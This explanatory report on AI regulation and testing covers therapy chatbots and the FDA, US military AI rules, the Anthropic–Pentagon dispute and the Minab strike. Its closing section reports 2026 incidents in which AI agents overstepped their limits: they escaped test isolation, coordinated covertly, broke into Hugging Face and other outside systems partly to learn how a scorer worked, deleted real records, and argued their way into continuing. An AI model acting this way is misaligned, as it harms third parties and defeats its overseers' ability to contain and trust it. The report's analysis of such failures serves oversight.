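Woebot was a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Alison Darcy, a research psychologist, launched it in 2017, and her company closed the app on 30 June 2025. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company raised $90 million in 2021. That year, the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to WB001, a version of Woebot for depression after childbirth.

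Darcy blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT (Aguilar, 2025). This problem began before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA's lack of guidance on testing products built on large language models then added uncertainty. Nine people stayed on to build something new, and Aguilar writes that they will "steer clear of FDA".

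Competition also contributed to the closure. A physician's blog post, *Woebot (2017–2025)*, quotes STAT's full article as saying that the closure was "largely attributable" to the FDA's requirements but "hastened by the new wave of conversational artificial intelligence". The post attributes both phrases to Darcy, though they may be the reporter's summary. If they reflect her view, they may overstate the role of regulation, because a founder may find it easier to blame a regulator than a better product. Neither account gives the cost of authorisation or the number of users lost to ChatGPT.

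Woebot's app had never needed FDA authorisation, so the agency's requirements probably contributed to its closure by affecting who would pay for it. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* includes the company's own statement that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved its versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers. Users needed an access code from a healthcare provider, employer or other partner, according to Woebot Labs' app store listing. An official from a federal health research agency told FDA advisers in November 2025 that health insurers tended to cover prescription products the FDA had cleared, but did not yet cover standalone conversational ones. Without authorisation, Woebot could operate legally but had a harder time earning money, while anyone could use ChatGPT for free.

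The trial registry supports part of Darcy's account. Woebot Health's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* compared WB001 with an educational app in a randomised, double-blind trial. It began in November 2022 at eight sites and stopped in May 2023 after enrolling seven women. The registry lists only "Internal company decision" as the reason. The company was therefore struggling with WB001 before it started testing language-model features, which Aguilar (2023) reported that August. But ChatGPT had been public for five months when the trial stopped, so the dates don't rule out competition as a cause.

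Woebot is therefore partial evidence of arbitrage. The rules did differ, and Darcy's team chose its next product partly to avoid the FDA. It is unclear whether that product will serve a purpose similar to Woebot's. Woebot had about 1.5 million users, according to the blog post, and nobody seems to have tracked where they went.

### What Woebot had shown and what its rivals must show

Woebot's makers had gathered a fair amount of evidence for their product, although the law didn't require it. In a randomised trial, college students who used Woebot for two weeks reported less depression and anxiety. Woebot Health also presented a study of 36,070 users and a six-week randomised trial of a version for new mothers. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, concludes that Woebot and similar early systems appear to reduce symptoms in the short term. This is modest support,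 since depression can last for years.

The app was also easier to check than a general-purpose chatbot, which writes a new answer each time. The company had scripted all of Woebot's dialogue, so psychologists could read it in advance, and users mostly chose their replies from a list.

A company that makes no medical claims can release a general-purpose chatbot, or a companion chatbot designed for friendship or romance, without giving the FDA evidence of benefit or safety. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that state attorneys general have brought most of the enforcement against chatbot companies so far. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also demanded that seven chatbot companies, including the makers of ChatGPT and Character.AI, show how they test for harm to children and teenagers, but the products had already reached millions of people.

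### The FDA's advisers consider an AI therapist

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence a generative AI therapist should need. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead discussed a hypothetical prescription product, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

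Committee members thought such a product could reach people sooner, especially in rural areas. They wanted trials with participants who resembled real patients and a stronger comparison group than people on a waiting list. They also wanted makers to measure how well people function in daily life and how often the software misses signs of danger. They thought testing could start under a clinician's supervision, which could then be loosened in steps. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that members wanted independent investigators to run long trials before anyone sold a version without a prescription.

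The FDA then made the hypothetical product more ambitious. In the final version for adults, people who felt sad but had never seen a clinician could buy it without a prescription, and it would diagnose and treat several conditions by itself. Members considered this version the riskiest and asked for a very high standard of evidence. This version is also the closest to how many people already use general-purpose chatbots at home.

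Speakers disagreed about whether the law should keep separating wellness from treatment. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the emotional-support app Ash, argued that generative wellness products could remain low-risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection applies more strongly to chatbots than to most wellness products because the user chooses the topic.

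Little public action followed. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page run by an app company, found no FDA guidance on mental health and no second meeting by 29 September 2026, although the agency's August discussion paper covers generative devices in general. The FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026. This shows that a narrow product that doesn't hold open conversations can be authorised, but Woebot's makers could not have learned from it how to test a language model.

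### State bans and relabelled apps

States have gone further than the FDA, but in different directions. The table combines a July 2026 guide to six states (Quartz, 2026) with details from the Associated Press story *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025).

| State | Approach |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Bans AI from holding therapy conversations or making therapeutic decisions alone; fines up to $10,000 |
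| Nevada | Bans AI products that claim to provide mental-health treatment; fines up to $15,000 |
| Utah | Allows therapy chatbots that protect health information and disclose that they aren't human |
| New York | Allows chatbots that detect a risk of self-harm and direct the user to crisis help |
| Texas and Pennsylvania | No new law; officials use older consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules |

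According to Shastri, many of the laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots because their makers don't market them for therapy. A ban on treatment claims therefore restricts a specialised app more than ChatGPT, even if both give the same advice to the same person.

Earkick is the clearest case of relabelling. The company at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, but adopted the word after users wrote it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025, weeks after Illinois passed its ban, Earkick changed its website's description of the chatbot from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Shastri reports no change to the software. The timing suggests the company was reacting to the rules, and the risk to users presumably stayed the same. However, the chief executive found the Illinois law "very muddy" and did not block users there, so the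 new wording may not have put Earkick outside the ban.

Slingshot, the maker of Ash, withdrew instead. It blocked new users in Illinois and showed them a message complaining that the law banned apps like Ash but left other chatbots unregulated. *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company also told British users that the app would no longer be available because it might break regulations there. These decisions show that rules affect where a company offers its product. They would be evidence of regulatory arbitrage only if the blocked users moved to something at least as risky, and Slingshot has an interest in saying that they did.

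Other therapy apps have closed for reasons unrelated to regulation. The founder of Yara AI shut it down because he thought it was too dangerous for people with serious mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). Counting every closure as a result of regulation would therefore overstate regulation's effect.

The bans may also discourage testing, because a company has less reason to pay for a trial if good evidence won't get it into the market. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College who develops a therapy chatbot, told Shastri that Illinois offers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. Illinois officials and the social workers who lobbied for the ban reply that therapy needs a licensed person's judgement and that a shortage of therapists doesn't justify giving patients a bot.

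### Emotional support from general-purpose chatbots

A large minority of people seem to use chatbots for emotional support, though the surveys measure different things. According to Medical Device Network, the charity Mental Health UK found in November 2025 that 37% of British adults had used AI chatbots for their mental health or wellbeing, which could include asking for tips on sleep. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* gives a range of 24% to 48.7% of users. RAPS traces the top figure to a survey of Americans with at least one mental-health condition, so it should not be applied to everyone.

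The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, the chatbot from Jacobson's laboratory, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that those who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. The FDA's advisers distrusted this kind of comparison. People on a waiting list get no attention, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the therapy and how much from having something to talk to.

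Therabot also differs from ChatGPT in ways that probably matter. Jacobson's team first trained models on support forums and therapy transcripts, but those models gave unsafe or useless replies. The team then wrote its own training examples with experts, and staff read every message during the trial and stepped in when necessary. Therabot was not widely available in late 2025, so the favourable results come from a product most people couldn't use.

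Not every trial has been favourable. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes a chatbot that did not help people during pregnancy or after birth, a group that overlaps with WB001's intended users. Results for one chatbot or condition don't necessarily apply to another.

Evidence of harm comes mostly from tests and individual cases. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* summarises work by Moore and colleagues, who found that widely used language models answered about one in five clinically sensitive prompts inappropriately and did worst on delusions. Later models may do better, and the error rate on chosen prompts doesn't measure the share of users who come to harm.

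The most serious claims are in lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT "coached" him to suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused the product. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, according to Mondaq. Even if courts uphold the allegations in both cases, that can't show how often chatbots cause harm or how many people they help.

### How economists measured arbitrage in mortgages

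Economists have measured something similar in US mortgage lending. The share of home loans made by "shadow banks", which don't take deposits and face lighter rules, nearly doubled from 2007 to 2015. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from technology.

The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change in places heavily affected by new burdens on banks with the change elsewhere. These burdens were higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, more lawsuits over past mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to OCC supervision when another agency closed.

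| Places where banks faced | Shadow banks' share before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large new burden | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| A small new burden | 28% | 36% | +8 points |

Better websites would attract borrowers in both kinds of place, so the 8-point rise stands for technology and other national trends. The estimated effect of the extra burden is

$$(50 - 30) - (36 - 28) = 12 \text{ points}$$

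This holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In the real data, banks shrank most where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

Using a model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of shadow banks' national growth to regulation and 30% to technology. The split depends on the model's assumptions. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* describes a May 2017 draft that gave up to 55% and 35%. Regulation was the larger cause in both versions. But customers chose online lenders even though they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Those borrowers resemble people who prefer ChatGPT to a scripted app.

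The 60% figure measures movement and is weak evidence of whether the risk fell. Online lenders depended almost entirely on mortgage-market support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, so much of the default risk probably ended up with them.

No one can calculate a percentage like this for the Woebot case. US law requires most mortgage lenders to report their loans, including where each house is. Only the chatbot company has a record of a conversation about a divorce, and it may not classify that conversation as emotional support. FDA rules apply equally across the country, so there are no lightly regulated states to compare with strict ones. Language models were also improving everywhere at the same time.

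The state bans make a better test possible. Researchers would need weekly usage data for therapy apps, companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots in each state, starting well before Illinois passed its ban in August 2025. They would also need the share of general-purpose chatbot conversations that concern emotional distress. If therapy apps lost users in Illinois, and conversations about distress rose more there than in states without a ban, the law probably moved people from therapy apps to general-purpose chatbots. Old versions of apps and their store descriptions could show whether firms changed their products or only how they described them.

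Measuring the risk would also require health data, such as symptom scores and emergency visits, for people who lost an app and similar people who kept it. This may no longer be possible for Woebot's former users, because the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July 2025.

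## The US military: testing rules, faster deployment and the supplier's own limits

The Pentagon has even more freedom from outside oversight than a chatbot company, which can avoid FDA review by changing how it describes its product. It writes the testing rules for its own weapons, decides which systems the rules cover and can waive parts of them. No outside regulator has to approve an American military AI system before use. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI that serves only military purposes.

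### What the weapons directive requires

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest published version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, although its software may find and rank possible targets.

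Testers have to check the hardware and software of both kinds, try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody planned. The weapon should complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or get the operator's input. If the software changes later, testers have to check that the safety features still work.

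Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Testing is still required under a waiver, but these officials no longer have to confirm that it took place.

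The directive calls for "rigorous" testing but sets no pass mark. For example, it gives no way to judge whether a drone that mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for a military one is accurate enough. A single pass mark would be hard to choose, since the same error rate matters more in a town than over open sea. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Congress has tried to fill part of this gap with the 2026 defence act, which, according to LawAI, requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses.

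On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, with publication only "where appropriate".

### Which military AI the directive covers

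| System | Testing under the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| Homing missile fired at a target that a person chose | Yes | No |
| Software that recommends targets to a person | Only if the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system | No |
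| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| Hacking tool | No | No |
| Planning tool or office chatbot | No | No |

Systems outside the directive may still go through other checks, such as security approval before they can run on a military network. But the exclusions matter for frontier risk because the directive leaves out all "cyberspace capabilities", even autonomous ones. An AI agent that breaks into enemy networks therefore needs no review under the directive, even though the same hacking ability alarmed bank supervisors in April 2026.

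*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon still thinks of autonomous weapons as drones and munitions. It proposes extending the definition to any software that can choose and attack targets without a person. This makes sense, because a program that directs 300 drones makes more of the important decisions than any one of them. The wider definition would still leave out software that recommends targets, as long as a person approves each strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours the smaller change of tightening the existing definitions.

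### Faster deployment and a smaller test office

The armed services do much of their own testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a separate Pentagon office that checks their work. For large programmes and others under its oversight, the office approves operational test plans and judges whether the results meet the standard. Its role is similar to that of a bank's model validators.

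In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff, reportedly from 94 to 45. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The office's duties under the 2023 directive haven't changed, so it has to do them with about half the people or look closely at fewer systems.

In June 2026, by contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would also make the same test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang considered its path through Congress uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

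In a strategy dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive. If the Senate bill passed, the board couldn't waive any parts of the directive that the bill made law.

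Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. If a team needs four weeks to test a planning tool properly, and three suppliers each release a new model every two months, the team would have 18 tests a year, or 72 weeks of work. The Pentagon would need a second team or shorter tests. Quick updates are reasonable in that a new model may fix faults in the old one, but it may also introduce faults that the last round of tests couldn't have found.

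The strategy also expands GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give general-purpose models to about three million civilian and military staff at all levels of classification. The three million is the Pentagon's target, and its announcement, *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, gave no figures for actual use. There is little need for a weapons test when an officer uses the platform to shorten an email. But the directive also would not cover her asking the same chatbot which buildings near a target are likely to be empty at night. As with consumer health chatbots, the rules depend more on the product's official purpose than on how people use it.

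The Pentagon will judge these projects partly by how fast it deploys them, how much people use them and how they affect missions. The usage figures would include cases where the system gave a confident wrong answer and nobody noticed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving each new model. They gave the model requests that resembled real work and compared its answers with a baseline and with human answers.

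Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Once the military had installed a model, the company could not change it, switch it off or read what users typed. The Pentagon therefore had much more control than a bank that rents a model over the internet.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

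Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given how much harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a commander who has to negotiate with a supplier during an operation may lose people. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception. Amodei replied publicly that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

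The dispute then moved quickly into the courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
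| 26 March | A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks one designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to pause the other |
| 27 August | The San Francisco judge rules that the first designation was unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The two rulings can both stand because the designations rest on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The San Francisco judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. In February Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei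 in an email that "we are very close here".

The Washington majority deferred more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

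For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The San Francisco ruling rejected the wider ban, which had covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Axios expected the government to appeal that ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Washington case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

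Better testing might have reduced the Pentagon's fear. Anthropic couldn't alter a model that the military had already installed, but it could in principle train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The San Francisco judge noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and had not explained why its tests would miss such a change. Those tests would probably catch a model that refused openly, but could miss one that did slightly worse work in rare situations. The judge, however, saw no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon would need good tests whichever supplier it chose.

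In banking and medicine, a regulator or buyer usually asks for evidence that a product is fit for a purpose, and the supplier tries to provide it. In this dispute, the supplier said its product was unfit for two purposes, and the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for them anyway. The Pentagon was objecting to a limit set by its supplier, but its own Directive 3000.09 would still have required tests, and usually senior approval, for an autonomous weapon built on Claude, whatever the contract allowed.

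The supplier's limits were also weak protection. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. A company's usage terms also depend on its own judgement about its product, and outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the test results.

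The June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to all suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is partly good assurance practice, and a bank would want similar control over the model behind its lending agent. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier that doubts whether its model is safe for some task may now hesitate to put that doubt in a contract.

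### What testing could have caught at Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal, long-term programme, according to CSIS.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November,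 so the causes remain uncertain.

Maven reportedly still used Claude at the time, because Hegseth's order had allowed up to six months to phase it out. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

If outdated intelligence was the main cause, an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed it. Suppose testers show the software 1,000 photographs of buildings and count how often it confuses a school with a barracks. The software could score perfectly and still fail when given a five-year-old photograph of a barracks that is now a school. Testers would have to plant old records in a practice database and see whether the software flagged them as old, or whether anyone using it noticed their age, to find that fault.

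They would also need to choose the sites carefully. If 0.5% of the sites on a target list have changed use, a list of 1,000 contains about five errors. The chance that a random sample of 200 sites contains none of them is roughly

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

Random checks on this scale would miss the problem more than a third of the time. It would be better to start with the oldest records and with sites close to homes, schools and hospitals.

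An exercise with real staff could reveal ignored warnings or over-reliance on AI, which a test of the software alone can't find because they are failures of people and procedures. Testers could slip wrong recommendations into a list of targets and count how many the staff reject, first at a slow pace and then at a fast one. A similar problem appeared in the British trial of health chatbots, where people using the models did much worse than the models did alone.

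Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the checking around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Planners may have prepared much of the list long before the war, which would have given them more time to check each site, but the information would also have had more time to go out of date.

Directive 3000.09 might not have led to such an exercise. It requires realistic testing of semi-autonomous weapons and of how people operate them, but it would cover Maven only if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a weapon system. Testing Claude by itself would have helped even less, because a language model can't tell from an undated record that a building has become a school.

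### Secrecy and urgency

Secrecy is a good reason to limit who tests military AI. An enemy could use a published list of a drone's failures to defeat the drone, and a realistic test of targeting software needs classified data. Testers who can handle such data are scarce, and British defence organisations also lack technical staff and secure computers.

But secrecy also removes other ways of finding faults. Researchers can test a health chatbot themselves, and anyone can read the FDA's record of device recalls. By contrast, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of failed attempts to learn how the Pentagon was conducting its senior reviews. A developer that can't see the military's requests may not hear about failures either, so it has less chance to fix them for its other customers. The military therefore needs testers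 with security clearance who don't answer to the programme they are testing. The operational test office already does this job, so secrecy is a weak reason for the cuts to it.

The case for faster deployment is strongest when troops have no good alternative. A system that detects nine out of ten incoming drones may be worth using before testers understand why it misses the tenth, if soldiers would otherwise get no warning. CSIS adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine.

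This argument doesn't apply equally to everything the Pentagon buys. In his strategy, Hegseth asks staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but the Pentagon can usually wait a few weeks for an office chatbot. Even for targeting software, the military could do much of the testing in peacetime, and CSIS recommends using training exercises to learn how autonomous systems fail. The military could have run an exercise with outdated records a year before the war with Iran, when it had much more time than after the war started.

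Congress is considering ways to learn from failures without making them public. The Senate draft would create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Records of near misses would be particularly useful for targeting software, because when staff heed a warning in time, there is no damage to investigate.

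## The 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own agents

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were running the models internally. Some were research versions that nobody could buy. Pentagon staff and cloud suppliers test a new model before the Pentagon installs it, but these break-ins happened at an earlier stage. No bank, hospital or army was using the agents, so the rules on how such organisations use AI did not apply.

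### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent has to break into practice software and bring back a "flag", a hidden string of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to know what the models were capable of. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack.

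The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal system for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

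The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they got each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the flags, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

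Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. "This is arguably unauthorized", one wrote during the attack. A test that measured only hacking ability would have scored these agents highly without showing whether they would stay within the limits of the exercise.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and then into one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

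OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and when security staff repaired the system, they also erased the agents' message board. But the leaders of the outage response did not know about the board or understand its importance, so testing resumed and the agents rebuilt it. OpenAI had no equivalent of a bank examiner, who could have read the May findings and come back in June to ask what the company had done about them.

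Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI noticed.

METR's figures are approximate, partly because its investigators used AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to read much of the material. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope of METR's work excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR stands by its conclusions but says that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether the report might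 discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

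All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard for such tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes what each model did:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library of code; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
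| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped after recognising that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The public had only this explanation for more than a month. By September Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and given it clearer signs that the systems were real. It mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that justified continuing,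 and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and that could not be solved by permitted means. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would act this way against a real target.

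Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released products have more safeguards. That is plausible, and it means a bank testing Claude for use on loan applications would probably never see the behaviour.

### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach of that site from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which also lacked the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data.

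OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. On 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government website, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face attack.

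The known damage was small. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient-level records or personal information. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the site's contents as non-sensitive but said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

### Who had power over the agents

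| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model was running | OpenAI's internal hacking test | Hacking exercises built by an outside partner | Inside OpenAI, on a research task |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | A security company, a company with the same name as a fictional target, and others | Services Australia |
| Who had power beforehand | No sector regulator | No sector regulator | Services Australia, over the website only |
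| Who acted afterwards | California's attorney general; METR, by agreement | METR, by agreement | Australia's government and parliament |
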